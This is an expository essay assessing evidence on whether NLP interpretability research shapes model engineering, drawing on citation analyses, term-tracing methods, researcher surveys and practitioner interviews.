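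Researchers cite the best-known interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. They cite the best-known NLP papers overall mostly for their methods. This difference is to be expected, because many of those papers introduce datasets such as HotpotQA, a collection of questions and answers, or models such as BART.

The background citations support the critics less than they first appear to, because the intent label depends on how a sentence is worded, and counting labels can therefore miss real uptake. Suppose a researcher writes that models tend to read refunds as complaints, cites the paper that found this, and then develops a training method to correct it. That citation might well be labeled "background", although the method would make no sense without the finding. Counting labels can also suggest uptake where there is none,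 since someone who runs a published probe on a finished model and changes nothing may still produce a "method" citation.

### Do influenced papers propose new methods?

To look more closely, Mosbach and colleagues took the ten most-cited interpretability papers and found 456 papers that the graph counts as non-interpretability work and that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by at least one of the ten. Two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts and noted each paper's themes. They did the same for three smaller groups:

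| Papers | Number | Share proposing new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability papers that more than one survey respondent named as an influence | 29 | 24% |
| Most-cited interpretability papers | 50 | 26% or 36% |
| Most-cited other papers | 50 | 32% |
| Other papers highly influenced by the top ten interpretability papers | 456 | over 33% |

The four groups add up to 585, the total in the main text. The abstract gives 556 because it leaves out the 29 papers from the survey. Mosbach and colleagues also give two figures for new methods among the most-cited interpretability papers, 26% in the text and 36% in the appendix, and don't explain the difference.

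They present the last row of the table as concrete counterexamples to the claim that interpretability work doesn't influence improvements to models. A third of 456 is about 150 papers, which is more than a handful of exceptions. But the share isn't unusually high, since 32% of the most-cited papers outside interpretability propose new methods, whether or not interpretability work influenced them. To show that interpretability findings prompt people to invent methods, one would need to know what share of comparable papers that don't draw on such findings also propose new methods.

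Some of the 456 may be interpretability papers themselves. In the hand-labelling test, the classifier was wrong on 68 of 556 papers. Its precision was perfect, so every error must have been an interpretability paper that it missed. The researchers had therefore labelled as interpretability work 68 of the 506 papers that the classifier placed outside the field. In the worst case, all 68 are among the 456 and all propose new methods. That would leave about 80 new methods among 388 outside papers, or 21%, so counterexamples would remain, but far fewer of them.

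The examples that Mosbach and colleagues give also differ in what the later researchers took from the earlier work. Some papers propose new methods for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and cite an analysis of how such examples work. The analysis could easily have changed the design of those methods. Other papers propose methods for reducing social bias and cite two datasets that measure stereotypes. Those researchers may have used the datasets only to test methods they had already invented. That use counts as influence under the broad definition of interpretability research, but it isn't evidence for the value of looking inside models.

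A title and abstract usually don't show which of these happened. The two researchers agreed on over 90% of the themes, so they applied their categories consistently, but an abstract that presents a new method seldom explains where the idea came from. Finding out would require reading the passages that cite the earlier paper.

Even a clear acknowledgement would leave the counterfactual open, since Mosbach and colleagues have no comparison group of developers who worked without the findings.

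### The most influential papers outside the field

The evidence is less favourable for the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. Semantic Scholar marks 22 of them as highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the count alone doesn't establish it. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and when researchers built HotpotQA in 2018 there was less interpretability research to learn from. The count also needs a comparison with other subfields. Twenty-two would be remarkable if translation or dialogue research had highly influenced only five of the same 50 papers, but disappointing if every large subfield had reached 30. Without those figures, neither critics nor defenders can tell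 from the count whether interpretability does worse than it should.

The count rules out the strong claim that major advances in NLP generally depend on interpretability findings. If they did, the influence of those findings on most of the leading papers should be easy to find.

### A later claim about the same study

Two years later, Orgad and colleagues described the study much more negatively. They wrote that it showed the impact of interpretability papers to be mostly conceptual, and that most citations "do not credit changes to training, architecture, or evaluation". Mosbach and Geva co-wrote both papers, so the later description comes partly from people who worked on the study.

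But the 2024 paper doesn't report that result. The study didn't sort citations by whether researchers were crediting the cited work with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. The closest evidence is that researchers cite the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, but a background citation can explain why someone changed a model's training, as the refund example shows. The later claim also seems to conflict with the study's conclusion that many new methods build on interpretability findings, although they could both be true if most citations are routine and a minority matter.

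The claim may well be correct. Most citations of any paper probably don't credit it with changing anything, since researchers cite dozens of papers and redesign their systems because of very few. To test the claim, someone could read a random sample of passages citing interpretability papers and record any change attributed to the cited work. Repeating this for another subfield would show whether interpretability papers are credited with changes less often. Until then, the 2026 sentence is an informed opinion held by two of the study's authors and shouldn't count as one of its results.

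### Beyond ACL and EMNLP

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their starting set leaves out much of the field. It contains no papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and no posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Anthropic's blog, where researchers publish a lot of work on neurons and circuits. They believe 477 papers are enough to represent interpretability research in NLP, but they say their results can't show the impact of today's work. This is a serious limit because many of the methods under debate in 2026 became popular at the end of the study period or later.

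The graph is hard to extend beyond the conferences because there is no official track to start from. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that a search for the term returned mostly results about mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a model of a brain tumour. Adding "neural networks" to the search excluded relevant papers that don't use that phrase, and the database Web of Science returned only 24 papers.

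In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of papers from three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024 for words such as "interpretability". They used a language model to pick out 617 papers that are mainly about explaining models, and then to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers propose a new method and 76% demonstrate or discuss a concrete downstream impact, but only 11% include a study with users.

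These figures measure what interpretability researchers claim about their own work, and the survey doesn't track whether anyone later used it. The 76% includes papers that merely discuss an impact, so it doesn't show how many improved a model. The accuracy check covered only 25 of the questions. People's answers agreed with the language model's on 88% of them, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

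*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) gives better evidence on which methods spread beyond NLP. Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers through Semantic Scholar and used a language model to select the 2,009 that propose, use or discuss an interpretability method for text. The model also labeled each paper by research field and kind of method. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and found over 90% of the labels correct for each property.

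The researchers who explain how a model's internal components work are mostly in NLP. The share of papers that do this is about five times as high within NLP as outside it. In 2023 and 2024, mechanistic interpretability accounted for 15.2% of the NLP papers that used large language models and 2.6% of such papers in other fields. Researchers elsewhere preferred methods that explain an output without examining the model's components. Before large language models spread, these included LIME and SHAP, two tools that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Nearly half of the papers that used large language models relied on explanations that the model itself writes in plain language.

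Calderon and Reichart think that people outside NLP care less about internals and choose tools with convenient software. Both explanations fit the data. Better software might lead doctors and economists to use circuits if they avoid them only because the methods are hard to apply, but it won't if they have no use for circuits. Neuroscience is an exception, since 64% of its papers use probing. Neuroscientists use it to compare a model's internal representations with brain activity, so they evidently will work with activations when the method can help them answer a question they already have.

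This survey shows that people used a method, which is stronger evidence than a citation. It is still limited as evidence about engineering practice, because most of the users outside NLP don't build the models. Within NLP, where most of the developers are, the survey counts papers that propose an interpretability method together with papers that apply one, so a high share for mechanistic interpretability there could come entirely from interpretability researchers.

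*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of how AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, uses co-authorship rather than citation data, on the grounds that citations are noisy and an imperfect signal of how people receive an idea. The same approach could show how often interpretability researchers write papers with the people who train large models. A joint paper is a more direct channel for a finding than a citation, because the person who understands the finding and the person who can change the model have worked on the same project. Finding out whether the model changed as a result would still require examining the project itself.

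## Following findings and terms through later papers

Someone has to read the passages where researchers discuss a finding they cite to tell whether they used it or only mentioned it. Researchers used a finding if their own work would have come out differently without it.

Many passages lie somewhere in between, so it helps to sort them into four categories. Suppose a published paper shows that the retailer's model represents refunds as a single direction in its activations at the fourteenth layer, and that later layers turn this into a negative label. Researchers who cite it might do any of the following:

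- They name it in a list of recent work on sentiment models. This is a mention.
- They describe their own problem as "refund features leaking into the verdict", when plainer words would have done. This is framing.
- They present a training method that they would have built anyway, and cite the finding as a reason to expect it to work. This is justification.
- They retrain only the layers after the fourteenth, because the finding locates the error there. This is design input, and here the finding changed what somebody built.

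It is hard to tell whether a finding helped shape a method or only justified it, because researchers write up their work after finishing it and usually present their ideas in logical order. One test is to remove the finding and ask whether anyone could still specify the method. Without the refund finding, nobody could say which layers to retrain, but a method that retrains the whole model on corrected labels would stay the same, even if its inventors cite the finding. The test can give the wrong answer, because the researchers may have tried every layer, seen that the later ones worked best, and added the explanation afterwards. Finding that out would take dated code, notes or an interview.

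### Collecting the passages

Tracing a finding starts with choosing one narrow claim and listing the words people use for it, then dating the claim's first use. A simple word search can get that date badly wrong. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) identified 2,910 changes of meaning in the vocabulary of language research. One example is "attention", which shifted around 2015 from its everyday meaning to a technical one in neural networks, so a search for the word alone would date the technique far too early. The study used shifts in wording to predict later citations, and even a perfect prediction of citations would not show that anyone built something differently.

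The passages should come from the full text of later papers, not from abstracts. Counts should be shares of all papers published in a given year, because NLP is growing so fast that almost any word appears in more papers over time. The study also needs control terms from other subfields that are the same age and had similar early popularity. If a term from interpretability research spreads no faster and informs no more designs than a term from machine translation introduced the same year, its success is probably typical of new vocabulary in NLP.

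Two people should then code a random sample of passages without seeing each other's labels. The percentage on which they agree can mislead when nearly everything is a mention. If both coders handed out labels at random, 90% "mention" and 10% "design input", they would still agree on 82% of passages (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for such luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

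Coders who agree on 90% of these passages get κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which is mediocre. Mosbach and colleagues reported percentage agreement for the themes they coded, which isn't corrected for chance. Chance agreement matters less, though, when coders have many themes to choose from.

### How well software reads citations

People can read a few hundred passages, but a popular term may appear in thousands, which is a reason to automate the coding. Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues built a classifier for citations in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (2018). Two annotators with expertise in NLP first labelled 1,969 citations by hand and settled their disagreements. More than half (1,021) gave background, 365 used something from the cited paper, 344 compared or contrasted, 98 gave a motivation, 73 extended earlier work and 68 pointed to future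 work.

The classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.530, compared with 0.092 for labelling every citation "background". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Jurgens and colleagues then ran the classifier on 134,127 citations from over 20,000 papers. It is accurate enough to reveal broad patterns, but too unreliable to trust on a single citation.

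Language models do better. Vodička, Šmíd and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights and reached a macro F1 of 0.733 on ACL-ARC, a standard set of labelled citations from NLP papers. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) compared twelve versions of openly available models and found that fine-tuning the best one raised its F1 by a relative 4.3% on ACL-ARC and 8% on another dataset. These modest gains suggest that a language model can do most of what a fine-tuned one can without the extra training.

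But these categories fit the question about uptake no better than Semantic Scholar's labels do. "Motivation" is close to justification, but *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), an earlier version of the Jurgens study, suggests that the label usually means little. Its annotators also recorded whether each citation was essential for understanding the paper's contribution or only positioned the paper in the literature. They judged that 93% of motivation citations only positioned the paper.

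The same version shows why software does poorly on rare categories. About 26% of the citations were essential. The classifier found 56% of them, and 68% of those it labelled essential were. If its error rates stayed the same in a set of 1,000 citations of which only 50 were essential, it would find 28 and wrongly flag about 86 of the other 950, so about three-quarters of its positives would be false. Design input is probably rarer still. Software can therefore reduce the reading, but people have to check what it flags and a sample of what it rejects.

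How much text the software is given also matters. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of researchers who announce a new dataset that links German nouns to ImageNet, a large image database. The citation comes in the next sentence, which only describes ImageNet. If the software reads that sentence alone, the citation looks like background, although the new dataset depends on ImageNet.

Better software won't remove every difficulty, because competent readers may disagree about the purpose of a citation. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert made this objection in 1977, using a footnote about his own work. The footnote credited Price with introducing a distinction that Gilbert and Woolgar had "then reiterated". This looks like routine credit, but Gilbert thought it could also be a veiled rebuke, because he and Woolgar had not cited Price when they defined the distinction.

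Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave the footnote to OpenAI's GPT-5, which consistently labelled the citation as supplementary in 30 runs. Simons then supplied the full papers and asked for alternative readings, and got 450 of them in 90 runs. Changing the steps or examples in the prompt affected which readings came up most often. A model can therefore give the same label every time even when a citation is ambiguous, so anyone who uses a language model to code thousands of passages should repeat the job with several prompts and report how much the totals vary.

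Totals from different studies aren't comparable either, because, according to *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), every study introduces a new classification scheme. So researchers who want to know whether interpretability findings do worse than others have to code both groups themselves.

### Causes inferred from word counts

A more radical way to save reading is to infer influence from statistics about terms. Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, tried this on 55,366 NLP papers from 1979 to 2022. Their software tagged the tasks, methods, datasets and metrics in each paper, with F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.78 when partial matches count as correct. They then calculated how the popularity of a task changed between two years, and how much its association with a given term changed:

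popularity change = (share of papers on the task in year 2 − share in year 1) / years between

term change = |C₁ − C₂| / (all such co-occurrences for terms of the same type, both years)

C₁ and C₂ are the number of times the term and the task occur in the same sentence in the first and second years. Suppose "transformer" occurs with "machine translation" 10 times in the first year and 60 times in the second, and the total for all methods over both years is 200. The term change is (60 − 10)/200, or 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the count fell from 60 to 10, so the measure doesn't distinguish a method that is taking over from one that is disappearing.

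Pramanick and colleagues used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to infer what causes what. It relies on an asymmetry in data that don't follow a bell curve. If *x* causes *y*, subtracting the effect of *x* from *y* leaves a remainder that is independent of *x*, but subtracting the apparent effect of *y* from *x* leaves a remainder that still depends on *y*. They conclude that tasks and methods are the main drivers of NLP research, followed by datasets, and that metrics matter little.

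This conclusion holds only if no unmeasured factor drives both the terms and the tasks. Cheaper computing power, for example, could have made both transformers and research on translation more popular. Pramanick and colleagues added random noise to the term changes and found that every causal link kept a probability above 0.5. But this check does little to rule out a common cause, which would affect both the terms and the tasks, because the noise affects only the terms. Their analysis also left out funding and researchers' affiliations. *Identifying Causal Influences on Publication Trends and Behavior* (2021) comes closer to accounting for common causes because it adjusts for proxies of authors' reputation, productivity and collaborations.

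The estimates are hard to believe as a ranking. For machine translation in 2018–2022, the estimated effect is 0.2515 for transformers and 0.2507 for METEOR, a formula for scoring translations. Transformers replaced earlier methods of building translation systems. If the analysis can barely distinguish them from a scoring formula, it isn't much use for measuring subtler influences.

A more basic obstacle for interpretability research is that the software has no category for findings. It records only tasks, methods, datasets and metrics, so the claim that a certain layer works as a memory could never appear among the causes, however influential it was. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against the value of such claims.

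### Three terms from interpretability research

Mosbach and colleagues describe "key-value memories" and "residual stream", two terms from influential interpretability papers, as novel metaphors for understanding models. They don't count how often later researchers use either term. A closer look at these terms and a third, "superposition", shows that a rising count wouldn't mean much until someone had coded the passages that use them.

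In a transformer, each layer adds its output to what it received:

h_next = h + F(h)

Elhage and colleagues described this running sum in 2021 as a residual stream that layers read from and write to. The original transformer already had these additions in 2017, so finding them in a new model is not evidence of uptake. People now often use "residual stream" just to name a location in the model. Researchers who steer a model may write that they add a direction to the residual stream, but they could write "to the layer's output" and run the same experiment. A coder should count that use as framing. Design input would require a choice that follows from the metaphor, such as widening the shared channel while leaving the layers unchanged.

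"Key-value memories" is the description that Geva and colleagues gave of feed-forward layers in 2021. Leaving out some details, such a layer computes

output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

The layer compares its input *x* with many stored patterns *k* (the keys), and each match adds the corresponding vector *v* (the value) to the output. A search for the term also finds unrelated papers, including some on an earlier design called key-value memory networks and some on the computer memory that stores attention layers' own keys and values.

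The 2022 editing method of Meng and colleagues is a good candidate for design input. They treat a matrix of weights *W* as a memory, choose a key *k* for the subject of a fact and a value *v* for the new fact, and change *W* so that *Wk* = *v*. Without the idea that the layer is a memory, it is unclear why anyone would change that matrix in that way. Still, someone might have tried it on language models without the 2021 paper, because the mathematics of storing pairs of vectors in a matrix dates from the 1970s. Calderon and Reichart cite related work by Dai and colleagues, who located neurons tied to particular facts and altered them to edit the facts. Dai and colleagues found these neurons using attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to an answer. A coder would have to read their paper closely to judge whether they used the memory idea to decide where to look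 or only to explain what they found.

Superposition is the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a model can fit three features by placing them 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two have readings of −0.5 instead of 0. A model that sets negative values to zero removes this error, so the arrangement works well as long as the features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues popularized the idea in 2022 with experiments on very small networks, but the term had already appeared in NLP. Arora and colleagues wrote in a 2018 paper that a word's several senses lie in "linear superposition" within its embedding. Physicists have used the word for far longer, so a search that includes papers on quantum computing will return many irrelevant results.

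The sparse autoencoder is the clearest example of a design that depends on superposition. It has more features than the activations have dimensions, which makes sense only if models represent more features than they have dimensions. This is a real use of the finding, but by other interpretability researchers, so on its own it gives critics no reason to change their minds about engineering practice.

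### Counting too much and too little

As "residual stream" illustrates, a term can spread while the finding behind it does no work. The following invented figures show how much a careful reading might shrink a count of 200 papers:

| Papers that… (illustrative numbers) | Left |
|---|---|
| contain the term | 200 |
| use it in the relevant sense | 170 |
| do more than mention the finding | 80 |
| do more than borrow its vocabulary | 45 |
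| credit a design choice to it, beyond a justification | 18 |
| could not specify that choice without it | 11 |
| come from outside interpretability research | 5 |

Five papers out of 200 may be a normal result, even though it looks low. If 12 out of 200 papers remained after the same steps for a control term, the difference would still not be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Researchers would have to pool many findings and many controls to compare groups this small.

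The opposite error is to miss people who use a finding without citing it or mentioning its term. A researcher may hear about the refund direction in a talk, retrain the later layers, and write only that this "worked best in early experiments". A successful finding can also become so familiar that people stop citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation".

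Estimating these missing cases requires reading papers that don't contain the term. Suppose 3,000 such papers propose new methods. Software could help identify them. In *The Nature of NLP*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues trained a model on nearly 2,000 annotated abstracts to classify contributions by type, then applied it to about 29,000 papers. If coders read a random 300 of the 3,000 and find two that rely on the finding, the best estimate for all 3,000 is 20, four times as many as the search for the term produced. But with only two cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 2 to 70. Searching for paraphrases of the claim would probably turn up more cases for the same effort, but only where researchers wrote down what they had relied on.

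## What researchers and practitioners say

Surveys and interviews can reveal influence that citation counts and word searches miss, such as when someone hears a finding in a talk and uses it without citing it. But they rely on people's own judgments of what influenced them. Language researchers say interpretability research matters a lot, though least for the engineering of large models. Practitioners who use explanations say they often need them but are mostly dissatisfied with the methods they have.

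### A survey of language researchers

Mosbach and colleagues ran an online survey from 19 March to 7 June 2024 to complement their citation study. They advertised it in their own networks, on social media and on mailing lists. Of the 138 people who answered, 61% don't work on interpretability. The questionnaire used the study's broad definition of interpretability, so respondents were judging research on training dynamics and bias as well as on neurons.

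Nearly all of them (133) consider the work important. When they ticked their reasons, 90% chose understanding what models can and can't do, while 50% chose improving what models can do. They also ticked the ways in which the research influences their own work:

| Interpretability research… | Respondents who work on it | Respondents who don't |
|---|---|---|
| gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
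| changes their view of what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine respondents said that interpretability research has no influence on their work. The median respondent outside the field "sometimes" uses its concepts, such as probing or induction heads, in day-to-day work, and the median respondent within the field "often" does.

Answers from people outside interpretability are more informative, since those who work on it almost inevitably get ideas from it. Sixty percent is high for a subfield that critics say has little impact. But a research idea may never lead to a change in a model, and the survey's options covered only ideas, understanding and tools for studying models. A respondent who had redesigned a training run because of a finding would have had to write that under "other".

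Respondents also rated two statements about the previous five years of progress in NLP. Most agreed that progress would have been slower without interpretability findings, and most disagreed that it would have been impossible. The first statement is easy to agree with, and researchers would probably say the same about work on translation or dialogue, but the survey had no such question for comparison. One respondent complained that the questions about usefulness were absolute rather than relative, because research can help without being the best use of limited time and money. This objection is serious because critics often argue that a simpler approach would have worked just as well.

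### Engineering comes last

Mosbach and colleagues also asked how important interpretability research is to five areas of NLP. Most respondents called it very important for work on bias (72%) and reasoning (63%). The most common answer was "somewhat important" for multilingual work, multimodal learning (which combines text with images or other data) and the engineering of large language models. Respondents rated engineering lowest, with 31% choosing "not important" and 47% "somewhat important", which leaves about 22% for "very important".

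How far the 31% supports the criticism depends on what respondents understood by "engineering". A list of research areas earlier in the questionnaire describes engineering for large models as distributed training, running models on different hardware, training dynamics and unstable optimisation. Anyone who remembered that description was judging whether interpretability helps to keep a large training run stable, which most of the field is not trying to do. Engineers also choose training data and evaluations, but respondents may have counted those choices under bias or reasoning. For example, if the retailer's engineers relabel some refund reviews because of what a researcher found inside the model, they have changed their engineering practice, but few people would think that change fits the questionnaire's description.

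Few respondents seem to have had first-hand knowledge of the area either. The published table of their research fields includes fields that only ten people selected but not the engineering of large models, so fewer than ten people probably chose it. The 31% therefore mostly reflects what other researchers think engineers need.

The low ranking has some independent support. Mosbach and colleagues point out that the papers most influenced by interpretability research often deal with bias and reasoning, and less often with pre-training and new architectures.

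### Who answered

The sample consists mainly of junior researchers. Doctoral students make up 41.3% of it, and only five respondents are full professors. Only one is an industry practitioner who isn't a researcher. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore reflect research more than industrial applications.

However, the sample also includes 27 industry researchers, about a fifth of the total. Some of them may well train large models, and their answers would be the most relevant to engineering practice. The published results separate interpretability researchers from other respondents but don't separate industry from academia, so they don't show whether the industry researchers were more or less enthusiastic than the students.

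Who chooses to answer a survey can also skew its results. This survey's title said it was about the impact of interpretability research, and people who care about a subject are more likely to spend twelve minutes answering questions about it. About 39% of respondents work on interpretability, while roughly 7% of papers at the two conferences in the citation study are on the subject. Mosbach and colleagues encouraged people with no exposure to the field to take part, and used public mailing lists to reach beyond their own contacts. These steps let more people see the invitation, but uninterested people could still decline it.

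An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 researchers outside the field see the invitation, and 430 of them get ideas from interpretability research. If 20% of those 430 answer and 10% of the other 570 do, the survey receives 86 answers from people who get ideas and 57 from people who don't. The share among respondents is then 60%, the same as the reported figure, although the true share is 43%.

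The same imbalance would only slightly lower the share who consider the work important, from 96% to about 93%. So readers can be fairly confident that most NLP researchers value interpretability research, but much less confident about how many of them use it.

### Why insiders are less impressed

Respondents tend to rate interpretability's effect on progress lower if they work on interpretability, read more of it, or use its concepts more often. Mosbach and colleagues call this surprising and offer two main explanations. Insiders may judge the work more accurately because they know it better, or they may be judging different papers, since specialists read many average papers while outsiders mostly see the famous ones. The two groups might also read about different topics, differ in experience, or mean different things by "progress".

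If insiders know better, the outsiders' praise is too generous. If the two groups read different papers, both may be right, since a field can produce a few very useful findings and a lot of work that nobody needs. Researchers could test these explanations by asking both groups to rate the same papers. If insiders still gave lower ratings, differences in reading couldn't be the reason.

Selection bias could also produce the gap. Insiders have a reason to answer a survey about their own field even when they are disappointed with it, while outsiders who think the field is a waste of time will probably ignore the invitation. The outsiders who answer would then be unusually favorable toward the field, and the insiders would look harsh by comparison.

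People who value the field and people who don't both worry about its practical usefulness. Of the 42 respondents who wrote about what is missing from current work, about a quarter wanted a bigger picture and a more unified understanding. The next most frequent complaints were that the work isn't useful in practice, doesn't improve models and isn't actionable. Another 10% mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. The few who called the field unimportant raised similar concerns, and they often added that a good model needs only scale and performance. But several respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the premise that interpretability research should be judged by its impact on NLP.

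At least one reviewer at the ICML 2025 workshop found the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of submissions. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers in the field often fail to say what people could do with their findings.

The figure could reflect very few objections. If every paper had three reviewers who judged it independently, each reviewer would need to object to only about 8% of papers to produce it. The figure could also be too low, because a reviewer who noticed the problem may have written about a worse one instead. The share of papers that most of their reviewers flagged would be more useful, as would the same count at a workshop in another subfield. Even those figures would measure only how well papers explain their practical use, because reviewers can't know whether anyone will follow a paper's suggestions.

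### Practitioners and their tools

People who deploy models have mostly been asked about a narrower set of methods. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who didn't use explanation tools and described what they hoped to get from them. Many struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some wanted to know which inputs they could drop. The researchers interviewed the other thirty or so to learn how their organisations had deployed explanations.

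The most common technique in those deployments was feature importance, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. Organisations usually calculated it with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Suppose the retailer's model gives a review a 20% chance of being negative when two phrases, "cracked" and "money back", are both hidden. With only "cracked" visible the chance is 50%, with only "money back" it is 60%, and with both it is 80%. The Shapley value of "money back" is its average effect over the two orders in which the phrases could appear:

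½ × [(60 − 20) + (80 − 50)] = 35 percentage points

"Cracked" gets the remaining 25 points of the 60-point rise. The engineers now know that the refund phrase matters more, but they have learned nothing about where in the model the error arises.

Bhatt and colleagues found that machine learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, mainly to debug models and check them before release. The people affected by a model's decisions rarely saw any. Engineers compared explanations with their own intuition or an expert's and investigated any differences. This is a real engineering use, but an explanation that agrees with the engineer's intuition gives no reason to change anything. Some organisations had other motives. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups" and was sometimes just a formality.

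None of the interviewees had deployed a global technique, which tries to explain a model as a whole, for example by identifying the concepts it has learned. Some had studied such techniques in research. This was in 2019, before the current wave of work on circuits and sparse autoencoders, so it is weak evidence about those methods. It does show that these engineers were already using explanations without the more ambitious kind of interpretability. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average company.

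Newer interviews suggest that little had changed for language models by 2024. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024, about two-thirds of them from industry. Eight had used SHAP, the popular software for Shapley values, and seven had used LIME. The other methods they named mostly scored the importance of words. Nobody in the published results mentions using circuits or sparse autoencoders.

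Eleven of the 15 participants said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Dhaini and colleagues had looked for people with at least two years' experience in explainable language processing, and 80 of the 94 they first contacted didn't volunteer. The group is so small and unusual that the exact share means little. But these people had chosen to work on explanations, so their dissatisfaction is unlikely to come from prejudice against the subject.

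The interviewees still used the methods. Explanations were a main requirement in seven of their projects, often in fields such as finance and medicine, and the most common motive was to justify a model's outputs to clients, users or regulators. Several interviewees also wanted to debug models. An engineer who has to supply an explanation will run SHAP whether or not it helps improve the model, so a high rate of use is weak evidence that the tool affects engineering decisions.

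Some of the obstacles interviewees described come from the methods themselves. SHAP and LIME have to run a model many times on altered inputs, and interviewees found such methods infeasible for large language models. They also had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Other obstacles were more mundane, such as unmaintained software libraries.

Better software would not remove all of these difficulties. In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. The practitioners had nearly identical problems with interpretability methods, even though their tasks varied. These problems arose from how they formulated the question, the social nature of the investigations and non-standard practices. A more accurate method won't help a team that hasn't decided what it wants to know. The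 retailer's engineers might ask why the model is wrong about refunds, which words drive its errors or which layer to retrain, and each question calls for a different tool.

Social factors matter because an investigation may involve several people with different responsibilities. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) used the accounts of 22 practitioners to identify the roles that people in an organisation play in making sense of models. The person who runs the tool may not be the one who can change the training data, so a useful finding can fail to reach someone able to act on it.

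### Sincere answers can be wrong

People can believe a tool has helped them even when they have missed most of what it could have shown them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset about people's incomes, a model trained on it and one of two explanation tools. The researchers designed the task around six common problems and planted most of them in the data. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

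On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Four saw something odd about age 38, and only one spotted that a single type of employer appeared under three names. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the tools' charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided it made sense.

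Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident in the model than the rest, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Across both groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready for deployment.

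The study had no group working without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools did more good than harm. But it does show that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Any of the 11 data scientists, even those who overlooked nearly everything, might sincerely have answered in the Mosbach survey that interpretability research provides useful tools.

Saying what influenced a past decision is even harder than judging a chart. Someone who changed a model two years ago has to remember what they knew at the time and which piece of that knowledge was decisive. They may credit a finding with a memorable name, such as induction heads, for a choice they actually made by trying several options and keeping the best. It is harder still to say whether progress would have been slower without interpretability research, because people have to imagine how five years of research would have gone without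 it. Their answers probably reflect how much they respect the field as well as what they know about its effects.

People may also be influenced by interpretability research without knowing it. An engineer may have learned from a colleague that the later layers are the ones to retrain, without hearing that the advice came from an interpretability paper. That engineer would wrongly say that the research has no effect on their work. This error makes the field look less useful, whereas selection and misplaced credit probably make it look more useful. Nobody has measured how large any of these errors are among NLP researchers, so we cannot reliably correct the 60% figure in either direction.

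## Three case histories from finding to engineering change

Backward tracing starts from a finished design and follows its features back to the ideas behind them. It relies on the dated papers, code and experiments that a published design leaves behind, because people often misremember what influenced them. Two US government agencies tried the method on a large scale in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions about the value of basic research.

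### Hindsight and TRACES

*Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined twenty weapon systems and other major military equipment, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. Teams of specialists compared each one with an older system that had roughly the same job, and looked for science and technology that the older system lacked. They traced these advances to "events", each defined as the appearance of a novel idea together with the work that examined or tested it. The teams identified 710 events, of which about 91% were technological and 9% scientific. Research done purely to extend knowledge accounted for about 0.3%, or roughly two events.

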